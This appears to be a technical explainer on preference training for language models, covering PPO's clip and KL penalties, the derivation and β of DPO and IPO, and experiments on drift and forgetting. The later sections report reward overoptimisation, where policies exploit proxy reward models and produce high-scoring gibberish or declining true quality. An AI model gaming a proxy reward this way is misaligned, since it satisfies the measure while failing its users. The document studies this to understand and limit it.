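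In the original robotics experiments, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues collected 2,048 timesteps at a time, split them into minibatches of 64 and went through them ten times, which makes 320 updates per batch. The clip had far more chances to take effect there than it does in a language model that gets one or two updates per batch, so its benefits in robotics may not carry over.

In some training systems, the ratios don't start at 1. Large projects often generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and Qi and colleagues show that the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. The differences in ratio are largest for rare tokens. Systems that generate and train at the same time may also use responses from a slightly older policy. If the ratio uses the probabilities recorded at generation, clipping can therefore remove some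 tokens' gradients on the first update, partly because of numerical error.

### Why the clip doesn't bound change within a batch

The clip removes the incentive to move a ratio further but doesn't pull it back. One large step can take a ratio from 1.1 to 1.5, where the token's own gradient is zero. Updates for other tokens can then push it further, because all tokens share the network's parameters. Wang and colleagues prove that a small enough update moves a clipped ratio further out if the gradient for the whole batch points in that direction. This condition held for 25% to 45% of the samples they checked, depending on the task. On almost all their benchmark tasks, some ratios exceeded 4, although the clip's upper limit was 1.2. Optimisers with momentum can add to the problem because they keep applying part of earlier gradients.

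Even if the sampled token's probability ratio stays within the clipping limits, the rest of the distribution can change. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the batch contains only the first. The policy could move to 0.5, 0.000001 and 0.499999. The sampled token's ratio is still 1, but KL(π_old ‖ π) is 3.6 nats, and it grows without limit as the second probability approaches zero. Wang and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever there are at least three actions. In a language model, most contexts in a batch occur once, so the clip typically applies to one token out of a vocabulary of many thousands.

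This is a worst case, and nothing in the objective encourages the policy to move that way. The infinite divergence also depends on putting the sampling policy first, as TRPO does. The same change produces a divergence of only 0.46 nats in the direction used to measure drift. If the ratios for all tokens, not just the sampled one, stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, KL(π_old ‖ π) could not exceed 0.22 nats. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) makes a similar point about total variation distance, for which ratios between 0.5 and 2 are enough to enforce a trust region. Clipping encourages such limits on sampled tokens but can't guarantee them. Wang and colleagues still found that clipping helped keep training stable.

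### Why the clip doesn't bound total drift

Because the ratios reset with each batch, a token's probability can grow by 20% every time. At that rate, a token that starts at 0.001 reaches 0.038 after 20 batches, 0.24 after 30 and 0.85 after 37. It is then 850 times as likely as it was at the start, although no ratio has exceeded 1.2. One of Ziegler and colleagues' runs had more than 50 times as many batches.

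A real token would rarely follow this path. As the policy produces a token more often, the value function learns to predict the resulting reward, and the token's advantage shrinks towards zero. But this depends on the reward, and a flawed reward model can keep rewarding new changes for a long time. A smaller ε slows the growth but sets no final limit. At ε = 0.1, the same rise takes 71 batches.

The KL penalty depends on the accumulated change. When the token's probability reaches 0.85, its log-ratio against the reference is 6.7, so at β = 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.67 from the reward each time the policy generates the token. If this penalty outweighs the token's benefit, the token's advantage becomes negative and the updates start to lower its probability. The clip then limits this decrease as well, to about 20% per batch.

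### PPO's own KL penalty

The 2017 paper also describes a version of PPO with a KL penalty in place of the clip:

objective = average of [ρ × A − β × KL(π_old ‖ π)]

This penalty measures distance from the sampling policy, so it serves the same purpose as the clip, unlike the penalty toward the reference. After each batch, the algorithm halves β if the measured divergence is below a target divided by 1.5, and doubles β if the divergence is above 1.5 times the target. With a target of 0.01 nats, a measured divergence of 0.02 nats doubles β for the next batch. Ziegler and colleagues' controller adjusts β much more gradually, by at most 2% per step.

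On seven simulated robotics tasks, the best clipped setting scored 0.82 and the best penalty setting scored 0.74, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0. The clip became the standard choice. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that a KL penalty can reproduce the clip's gradient exactly if its coefficient varies from sample to sample, with a jump at the edge of the clip range. The 2017 penalty applies one coefficient to all samples.

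Both penalties use the symbol β, and researchers sometimes confuse them. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, says the PPO paper penalizes divergence from a reference policy that is typically a pretrained language model. The PPO paper instead penalizes divergence from the sampling policy, and its experiments train robot controllers and game players rather than language models.

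The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty shows how much the choice of anchor matters. Suppose the penalty is β × KL(π ‖ π_old), the order that *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) uses, and each batch trains the policy all the way to its optimum. Each batch then multiplies the previous policy's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them. After n batches,

π_n(y) is proportional to π_start(y) × exp(n × r(y)/β)

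This is the optimum for a penalty toward the starting policy with coefficient β/n, which shrinks with every batch. In the earlier example with three responses, a penalty toward the sampling policy at β = 1 gives the third response a probability of 0.34 after one batch, 0.66 after two and over 0.999 after ten. A larger β slows this increase but doesn't prevent it. With a penalty toward the reference at β = 1, the optimum stays at 0.34 however many batches follow.

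PPO for language models therefore usually combines the clip with a penalty toward the reference:

| | Clip | KL penalty toward the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Sampling policy, replaced with each batch | Reference policy, frozen throughout |
| What it measures | Probability ratio of each sampled token | Log-ratio of each response, which averages to the drift |
| Time scale | The updates on one batch | The whole run |
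| Failure it guards against | Destructive updates based on stale data | Incoherent text and overoptimisation of the reward model |

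## How DPO is derived and what its β does

DPO replaces both the clip and the KL penalty with a single loss on pairs of responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives this loss from the formula that gives the best policy for a reward under a KL penalty. The paper rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy.

### From the best policy to a loss

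The best policy π* gives each response its reference probability times exp(r/β), divided by Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z is a sum over every possible response, so computing it is impractical. But it is the same for all responses to one prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. The last term therefore cancels:

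P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log [π*(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)] − β log [π*(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)])

In the earlier three-response example, the reference probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and the optimal probabilities at β = 1 are 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343. The log ratios of optimal to reference probabilities are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Each is lower than the true reward by log Z, which is 0.77, so the gaps between consecutive values are still exactly 1.

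Nobody knows π* in a real problem, so the last step puts the policy in training, π, in its place and adjusts it until the labellers' choices are as likely as possible. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l,

margin m = log [π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)] − log [π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)]

loss = −log σ(β × m)

This is the reward model's loss with the score replaced by β times the log-ratio, which is called the implicit reward. Training usually starts from the reference model, so every margin starts at zero and every pair starts with a loss of log 2, or about 0.69.

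Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution loses no generality. If the reference gives every response some probability, then for any reward function there is a policy whose implicit reward matches that function, up to a constant for each prompt. They assume the policy can be any distribution, but a real network can't represent every distribution.

The derivation also puts the implicit reward on the Bradley–Terry scale. A DPO β of 0.1 therefore corresponds to a KL coefficient of 0.1 only if the reward model's scores stay on that scale, and normalising them changes it.

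### What one update does

The gradient of the loss for one pair has three factors:

gradient = −β × σ(−β m) × [∇ log π(w|x) − ∇ log π(l|x)]

The bracketed term gives the direction of the update. A gradient descent step raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. The reference model affects only the weight in front of the bracket.

That weight, σ(−βm), is the probability that the implicit reward currently gives to the wrong choice. It is 0.5 for every pair at the start, falls to 0.1 once the model gives the labeller's choice 90%, and approaches 1 for a pair that the model ranks badly wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the language model degenerate. (An appendix to their paper prints the weight with its sign reversed, which would favour the pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The main text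 has it right.)

The remaining factor is β itself, which multiplies the gradient of every pair by the same amount.

### The margin that β implies

The model gives the preferred response a probability p of winning when β × m = log [p / (1 − p)], where m is the margin. For p = 90%, the logarithm is 2.197, so the margin must be 2.197/β.

| β | Margin for 73% | Margin for 90% | Margin for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
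| 0.01 | 100 nats | 220 nats | 460 nats |
| 0.1 | 10 nats | 22 nats | 46 nats |
| 0.5 | 2 nats | 4.4 nats | 9.2 nats |
| 1 | 1 nat | 2.2 nats | 4.6 nats |

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts. At β = 0.5, a policy that is 90% confident in the preference has multiplied the reference's odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by 81. At β = 0.1, it has multiplied them by about 3.5 billion. That factor is about 22 nats, or only 0.22 nats per token when spread over two responses of 50 tokens each.

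The margin is not the drift, because it compares two fixed responses from the dataset.

### Does a large β mean stronger or weaker updates?

Published descriptions of β contradict each other. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, treat β as the strength of the constraint toward the reference, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to it. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP2DPO*, write that a larger β enforces stronger updates and a smaller one anchors the policy more tightly. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, call β both the strength of the KL penalty and the inverse temperature of a classifier, which sets how steeply the probability of the preferred response rises with the margin. At a margin of 5 nats, that probability is 62% when β = 0.1 and 92% when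 β = 0.5.

A steep classifier has large gradients near a margin of zero and tiny ones further out. Multiplying the first two factors of the gradient shows the effect:

| Margin | Gradient multiplier at β = 0.1 | Gradient multiplier at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 5 nats | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 10 nats | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| 22 nats | 0.010 | 0.00001 |

At the start, the larger β gives a gradient five times as large. The two gradients are equal at about 5 nats, and beyond that the smaller β gives the larger one. A large β therefore makes early updates stronger but, if training runs long enough, keeps the final policy closer to the reference.

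In practice, changing β changes the size of even the first steps very little. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each parameter's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If every gradient is five times as large, so is the estimate, and the step stays about the same. RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues used, does the same division. The cancellation isn't exact, because Adam adds a small constant to the estimate and many training scripts cap large gradients first. Raising the learning rate is a more effective way to get larger steps.

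He and colleagues' statement about anchoring is therefore wrong for most DPO runs, although it could hold for a short run with plain gradient descent. Their method is a special case because it gives each pair its own β. Adam can't cancel differences between pairs in the same batch, so a pair with a larger β has more influence on the early updates. He and colleagues also prove that a per-pair β is not equivalent to a weight on the loss. A weight of 5 multiplies a pair's gradient by 5 at every margin, while a fivefold β also changes the margin at which the gradient fades.

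Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model at several values of β. The smaller β was, the more tokens had probabilities far from the reference model's, which fits the view that β keeps the trained model close to the reference.

### Why β changes units under length normalisation

Some versions of the loss divide each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens, so that long responses don't dominate. β then multiplies an average instead of a sum. For a response of 50 tokens,

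5 × (sum of log-ratios / 50) = 0.1 × (sum of log-ratios)

For 50-token responses, a β of 5 in a length-normalised loss is equivalent to a β of 0.1 in the ordinary loss, though it looks fifty times as strict. With a β of 5, the margin for a 90% preference probability is 2.197/5, or 0.44 nats per token. Over 50 tokens that comes to 22 nats, the same as in the ordinary loss with a β of 0.1.

Converting β between the length-normalised DPO loss and the ordinary one depends on response length. For a response of 200 tokens, a β of 5 applied to the average per-token log-ratio equals a β of 0.025 applied to the sum. If the preferred response has 50 tokens and the rejected one has 200, no single β in the ordinary loss reproduces the normalised loss, because normalising multiplies the two summed log-ratios by different amounts. Normalising therefore changes the training objective as well as the units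 of β. Two published β values can't be compared without knowing which form of the loss each team used.

### What DPO removes and what it keeps

| Part of the PPO pipeline | In DPO |
|---|---|
| Sampling responses during training | Removed; the pairs are fixed in advance |
| Separate reward model | Removed; the implicit reward replaces it |
| Value function | Removed; the loss compares whole responses |
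| Clip | Removed; there is no sampling policy to compare with |
| KL penalty | Replaced by the log-ratios and β in the loss |
| Reference policy | Kept |
| Learning rate and number of epochs | Kept |
| Human comparisons | Kept, and now the only text the policy trains on |

The learning rate and the number of epochs can matter as much as β. The loss defines a target margin for each pair, but these settings determine how much of that margin the policy reaches. A run at β = 0.01 that stops after a few hundred small steps may end up closer to the reference model than a long run at β = 0.1.

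The choice of reference model matters because DPO measures every margin relative to it. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model that wrote the responses. If that model isn't available, they first fine-tune another model on the preferred responses, so that the reference gives reasonable probabilities to text like that in the data.

### The loss doesn't measure drift

PPO applies its KL penalty to text the policy has just generated. Computing DPO's loss doesn't involve sampling from the policy, so the loss depends only on the differences between the log-ratios of responses in the dataset. If the policy starts producing a kind of response that isn't in the dataset, the loss may not change.

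Suppose the dataset in the three-response example compares only the first and second responses, and labellers prefer the second. Both policies below have the same odds between those two, so at β = 1 they have the same loss on the pair:

| Policy | First response | Second response | Third response | Loss | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.30 nats |
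| Another policy | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 2.23 nats |

If the third response were gibberish with a reference probability of one in a million, the second policy would have a drift of about 13.6 nats and the same loss.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, formalize this as a theorem about coverage, meaning how well the data represent the responses a policy might write. Their counterexample has three responses, and the reference gives the third zero probability. A DPO policy can fit the rewards of the other two with only a small error, but that error leaves some probability for the third response, which makes the KL divergence from the reference infinite. They prove a similar result for IPO, a later alternative to DPO.

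Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty avoids this if the reward model's scores are bounded, say between −R and R. The reference policy has no penalty and an average score of at least −R. The best policy must do at least as well after its penalty is subtracted, and its average score is at most R, so its penalty is at most 2R. Its KL divergence from the reference is therefore at most 2R/β, or 20 nats for R = 1 and β = 0.1. This bound holds even if the reward model's score for the third response is badly wrong.

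Song and colleagues also prove a guarantee for DPO. If no policy can make any response more than C times as likely as the reference does, DPO's shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to C times the square root of its average squared error on the reward. Language models give almost every sequence some probability, so C is finite. But C is at least as large as the number of possible sequences, which is about 10^235 for 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so the guarantee is not useful in practice by itself.

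A better defence is that a network doesn't adjust each response separately. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and a policy's preference for a response depends linearly on its features. All three start at a probability of 1/3. If labellers prefer the second response to the third, training raises the weight on the first feature and lowers the weight on the second. Moving each weight by 1 changes the probabilities to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Both responses in the data become less likely, while the first, which wasn't in the data, becomes more likely. If the labellers' preferences follow those features, the first response is also the best of the three. A fall in the probability of both responses in a pair is therefore not always a fault, though the same mechanism can promote bad text when the features don't match what labellers prefer.

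The policies in the counterexample are among those that minimise the loss, but training may not find them. Rafailov and colleagues measured drift in a sentiment task by sampling from each policy, and DPO got a higher reward than PPO at every level of drift. But Song and colleagues measured large drifts in models that summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO with their own method, HyPO, which adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty on the policy's own samples. The percentages are how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries, averaged over three seeds.

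| Model size | DPO drift | HyPO drift | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 44.9 nats | 27.1 nats | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 69.0 nats | 49.0 nats | 44.4% | 50.5% |

The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the smaller DPO model drifted by at least 0.85 nats per token, about twice the rate that Ziegler and colleagues allowed. HyPO drifted less and won more often, so some of DPO's drift apparently didn't help it win. The comparison doesn't show whether a larger β would have prevented that unhelpful drift.

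In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several policies on separate parts of the data and favour responses the policies agree on. When a model can set each response's probability separately, their guarantee requires the data to cover only one policy instead of all of them.

### Near-unanimous preferences

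The margin of 2.197/β assumes that 90% of labellers prefer one response and that the data include the labels of the 10% who disagree. If everyone prefers the same response, the Bradley–Terry model fits the data only with an infinite reward gap, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that the optimal policy then gives the rejected response zero probability, whatever the value of β.

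People rarely all prefer the same response, but a small sample of labels can make it look as if they do. If 80% of people prefer one response, three labellers will all choose it 51% of the time. A pair with only one label always looks unanimous. In that case, only similar pairs with the opposite label and the end of training limit how far the policy moves from the reference model.

For such a pair, β controls how fast the margin grows but doesn't set its final value. Under plain gradient descent on one pair, if the gradient in the bracket stays about the same size, each doubling of the training time late in the run adds roughly 0.69/β to the margin. That is 7 nats at β = 0.1 and 1.4 nats at β = 0.5. Adam may make the margin grow faster, because it partly compensates when all the gradients shrink together. The number of epochs and the learning rate determine where the margin stops, which is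 the clearest theoretical reason to doubt that β is the only setting that matters in DPO.

Reinforcement learning has the same problem in theory, since a perfectly fitted reward model would also give infinite rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice the reward model underfits, partly because developers regularise it. If its reward gap for a unanimous pair stops at 3, the best policy's margin at β = 0.1 is 30 nats, and further reinforcement learning doesn't raise it. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model, though Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that stopping training early can help.

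Their repair is IPO (identity preference optimization), which maximises the probability of being preferred instead of its log-odds. *A General Theoretical Paradigm* writes the coefficient as τ. With β as the symbol, the loss for a pair is

IPO loss = (m − 1/(2β))²

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives it as (β × m − ½)², which is the same loss multiplied by β². The loss is smallest at a finite margin, and a policy that overshoots gets pushed back. For a prompt with two possible responses, the best margins at β = 0.1 are:

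| Share of labellers who prefer the response | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 nats | 1 nat |
| 90% | 22 nats | 4 nats |
| 99% | 46 nats | 4.9 nats |
| 100% | No limit | 5 nats |

β means different things in DPO and IPO, so a comparison that sets both to 0.1 mostly tests the effect of moving different distances from the reference model. IPO also leaves the coverage problem unsolved. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO's loss controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities but doesn't keep either probability near its value under the reference model.

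### When the policy can't express the reward

The proof that DPO loses no generality assumes that the policy can represent any distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that when it can't, DPO finds the reward function closest to the true one among those the network can express. Which one is closest depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. If the network can express the true reward, DPO finds the same policy as reinforcement learning. Otherwise, the policy it learns can change with the mix of comparisons, even with unlimited data and no labelling errors.

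Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter θ. The responses' probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, and θ starts at zero, so all three are equally likely. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. DPO has to raise θ to favour the first over the third, but this also makes the second response less likely, even though it has the highest reward. With β = 1 and only those comparisons, θ rises to 1. The second response's probability falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. Reinforcement learning with the true reward would lower θ instead.

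A policy with one parameter is an extreme case, and language models have billions. Gopalan and colleagues reply that some misfit is still inevitable because there are far more possible prompts and responses than parameters. They are right, but this doesn't show how large the misfit is, and their general analysis assumes a β much larger than 1, where the policy barely moves. The comparison also favors reinforcement learning by giving it the true reward. In practice, it would use a learned reward model, which also has a limited number of parameters and is fit to the same lopsided preference data.

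### When the reference prefers the rejected response

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) claims that DPO and reinforcement learning have equivalent objectives only if the best policy gives every preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition fails when the reference favours the rejected response by more than the reward gap divided by β.

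Suppose the reward gap is 1 and β is 0.5, so the best margin is 2 nats. If the reference favours the rejected response by 3 nats, a policy with that margin still favours it by 1 nat, even though DPO's loss has improved.

The observation is correct, but the claim about equivalence doesn't follow from it. Replacing the reward with log-ratios is an identity, and it holds whichever response is more probable under the best policy. Yang and colleagues' own formula for the reinforcement learning optimum gives the same margin of 2 nats, and they acknowledge that this optimum can also give the rejected response the higher probability. Any method that optimises this objective exactly will leave some of the reference model's wrong preferences in place. Their remedy adds a constraint on the ranking, which changes the objective that both methods share.

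They also argue that gradients are small for such pairs, so the policy gets stuck. But at the start of training the policy equals the reference, so the weight is 0.5 for every pair, no matter how strongly the reference favours the wrong response. The weight falls later because the margin has grown, as happens with any other pair.

After DPO, a policy can rank a pair correctly by implicit reward and still give the rejected response a higher probability. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with the Mistral model, the SFT model used as the reference gave the preferred response a higher probability in 43.5% of validation pairs. After DPO at β = 0.1, 71.8% of pairs were ranked correctly by implicit reward, but only 49.5% by the policy's own probabilities. At β = 0.005, these figures rose to 76.6% and 70.4%. The smaller β let the policy reverse more of the reference model's rankings, but it also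 moved more tokens far from their original probabilities.

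## Experiments that vary how far a model drifts

Two runs with the same KL coefficient can drift by different amounts, so the most useful experiments plot results against the KL divergence each run reached. Researchers first measured how much reward a model could gain for a given amount of drift, then whether that gain reflected real improvement, and more recently how much the model forgets as it drifts.

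### Reward against drift when the reward is known

Ziegler and colleagues plotted such a curve in 2019 for their sentiment task, using a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. The reward was the classifier's log-odds that a text was positive, so a score of 0 means a 50% chance and 3 means 95%. The plot also showed their estimate of the highest reward possible at each level of drift. The PPO runs came close to this estimate only with longer training.

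The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty predicts the rough shape of that upper limit. Suppose rewards under the reference follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. Multiplying the reference's probabilities by exp(r/β) moves the bell curve up by s²/β and leaves its width unchanged. The drift is then s²/(2β²), and eliminating β gives

gain in reward = s × √(2 × KL)

If rewards follow a bell curve, a drift of 2 nats can raise the average reward by 2 standard deviations, and a drift of 8 nats can raise it by 4. Real rewards don't follow a bell curve exactly, but this pattern is a good reason to plot reward against the square root of KL.

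In the sentiment task, measured reward kept rising as the model drifted further, even beyond the range where the researchers could estimate the optimum. The curve does not show when drift becomes harmful, because the classifier's score was used both to train the model and to evaluate it. The gibberish from the run without a penalty scored about +8 on average. The classifier was also a poor substitute for human judgement. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a second model on 5,000 human comparisons, labellers preferred its continuations to those of the classifier-trained model 77% of the time.

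### Reward against drift when the reward is a proxy

To find out when drift starts to do harm, researchers need a measure of quality that is separate from the training reward. Collecting human labels at every point on dozens of curves would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

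The experiments used two optimisation methods, best-of-n sampling and PPO. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the untrained policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its drift is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

With both methods, the gold score rose and later fell, while the proxy score continued to climb. Writing d for √KL, the fitted curves are

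best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The untrained policy scores 0, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. (They are α and β in the paper, but this β is not a KL coefficient.) The second formula does not hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(a/b − 1). The formulas also imply how much a run loses by missing its peak:

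| Drift, relative to the drift at the peak | Best-of-n: share of the peak gain | Reinforcement learning: share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |
| Nine times | −300% | −30% |

On these curves, a reinforcement learning run that drifts twice as far as the peak loses only 8% of the possible gain. Staying within roughly a factor of two of the peak therefore matters more than finding it exactly.

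Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. That formula also extrapolated from small drifts to larger ones, but the researchers had already seen the data on larger drifts when they chose it.

The location of the peak depended mainly on the reward model. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a stayed about the same for every size of proxy, while b fell as the proxies grew, so a policy could drift further against a larger proxy before its gold score declined. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, they did little better than chance, even after four passes through the same comparisons. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, although two sizes are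 too few to establish a trend.

Random error in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. If quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves, then

real gain = proxy gain × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

With equal variances, quality rises half as fast as the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality they observed mostly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops improving the answers. Kwa and colleagues similarly suspect that overoptimisation comes from errors that depend on quality.

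### What changing the KL coefficient did

In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. The optimum under a KL penalty has the highest proxy score of any policy with the same KL, so a penalised run should get a higher proxy score at a given KL than an unpenalised one. It did, but its gold score at that KL was not measurably better.

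The penalty coefficient mainly determined where drift stopped. KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when there was no penalty, but levelled off when the penalty was large enough. Gao and colleagues compare this to early stopping. A run that settles at 20 nats because of its penalty would have about the same gold score as an unpenalised run stopped at 20 nats. The penalised run would have a higher proxy score, though, which would make it look better than it is.

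This result weakens the case for the KL penalty as a defence against a faulty reward model. The penalty changed where a run ended up on the curve but did not improve the curve itself. It is still more practical than stopping a run by hand, which requires the developer to choose the right step. The result also fits the gibberish in the sentiment task, since a long run with no penalty would end up far past the curve's peak. If DPO behaves in the same way, training for fewer epochs could have much of the same effect as a larger β.

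The finding needs more replication. It comes from one combination of model sizes, with mostly default PPO settings, and Gao and colleagues warn that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. In their runs, PPO's built-in limit on how fast the policy changes also seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty did, and they couldn't explain why.

### What later work confirmed and added

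The rise and fall of the gold score has held up, and researchers have since found it in DPO as well. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model responses as draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s and prove that, with M comparisons and a drift of at most K nats,

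gain in true reward ≤ s × √(2 × min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

Here p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term in the minimum gives the same square-root curve as before. The second is an upper limit that depends on the data, so drift beyond log(1 + 2pM) can't raise the minimum.

The ceiling rises very slowly as comparisons are added. Ten times as many justify only about 2.3 more nats of drift, and if p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by 37%. Developers can't use the formula to decide how many nats to allow, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. The formula also describes the gain levelling off, not falling. The proof that a policy can come close to the ceiling uses the best estimate of reward that the data allow, whereas a trained proxy makes errors that further optimisation can exploit.

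Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach with n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, the proposed curve in √(log M) fitted these peaks with an R² (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a curve in √M. A curve in plain log M fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990, so that experiment can't distinguish it from the proposed rule. The results for the larger proxies did favour the proposed rule when the labels had no noise.

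They also replaced best-of-n sampling with the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, reweighting 8,192 sampled responses per prompt by their proxy scores. The peaks followed the same rule as with best-of-n. Neither experiment trained a policy, so the results show how much optimisation a reward model can support, but not what PPO would do with that reward model.

Another way to allow more drift is to retrain the reward model on the policy's new responses. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k equal stages, with a new proxy for each, adds b × d × log k to the gold score. At the drift where a single-stage run peaks, two stages would give 1.69 times the gain. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same and that the stages' values of d add up. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier used human labellers to compare policies trained with and without continued updates to the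 reward model. Labellers preferred the policy trained with updates in 64% of cases for Reddit summaries and 65% for news summaries, while the sentiment comparison was a tie. Results varied considerably between runs, and the team didn't have the budget to repeat them with many seeds.

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, so an error in one has less effect. Aouad et al. cite Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. as evidence that ensembles reduce overoptimisation, though Eisenstein et al. conclude that ensembles don't eliminate it. Averaging would not remove errors that all the models share.

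### Drift and forgetting

Preference training can also damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tracked this in the 3-billion-parameter model OpenLLaMA. In the main runs, the model wrote several responses to each prompt, trained on the one with the highest reward, and repeated the process. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got worse. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

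They tried several remedies, including early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights, and a penalty on differences between the old and new models' output probabilities. These reduced forgetting but also reduced the reward. Model averaging gave a better compromise than nearly all of them. It mixes the two models' weights after training:

averaged weights = (1 − α) × weights before + α × weights after

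Trying another value of α needs no further training. Lin and colleagues reported similar conclusions when they compared averaging with a KL penalty in PPO. Averaging also beat replaying pretraining text, the remedy used for InstructGPT, on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much replayed text as preference data. This may be because the replayed text covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining corpus. A KL penalty can limit forgetting, but it wasn't the most efficient way to do so in these experiments.

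In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting regardless of training method. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with supervised fine-tuning in some runs and GRPO in others. GRPO is a relative of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt instead of using a value function. The GRPO runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. Scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed as the model learned the new task with GRPO, but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning, most of all after training on mathematics.

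The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task's prompts. KL(original ‖ trained) predicted forgetting slightly better than KL(trained ‖ original), the order used to measure drift.

| Quantity | R² for predicting forgetting in a toy task |
|---|---|
| KL(π_ref ‖ π) | 0.96 |
| KL(π ‖ π_ref), the order used for drift | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
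| Change in weights, adjusted for importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.55 |
| Total absolute change in weights | 0.34 |

These figures come from a small network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even, with pictures of clothing as the old task. For the language models, the R² was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in estimating KL and accuracy, which is plausible, but the 0.96 is not a result about language models.

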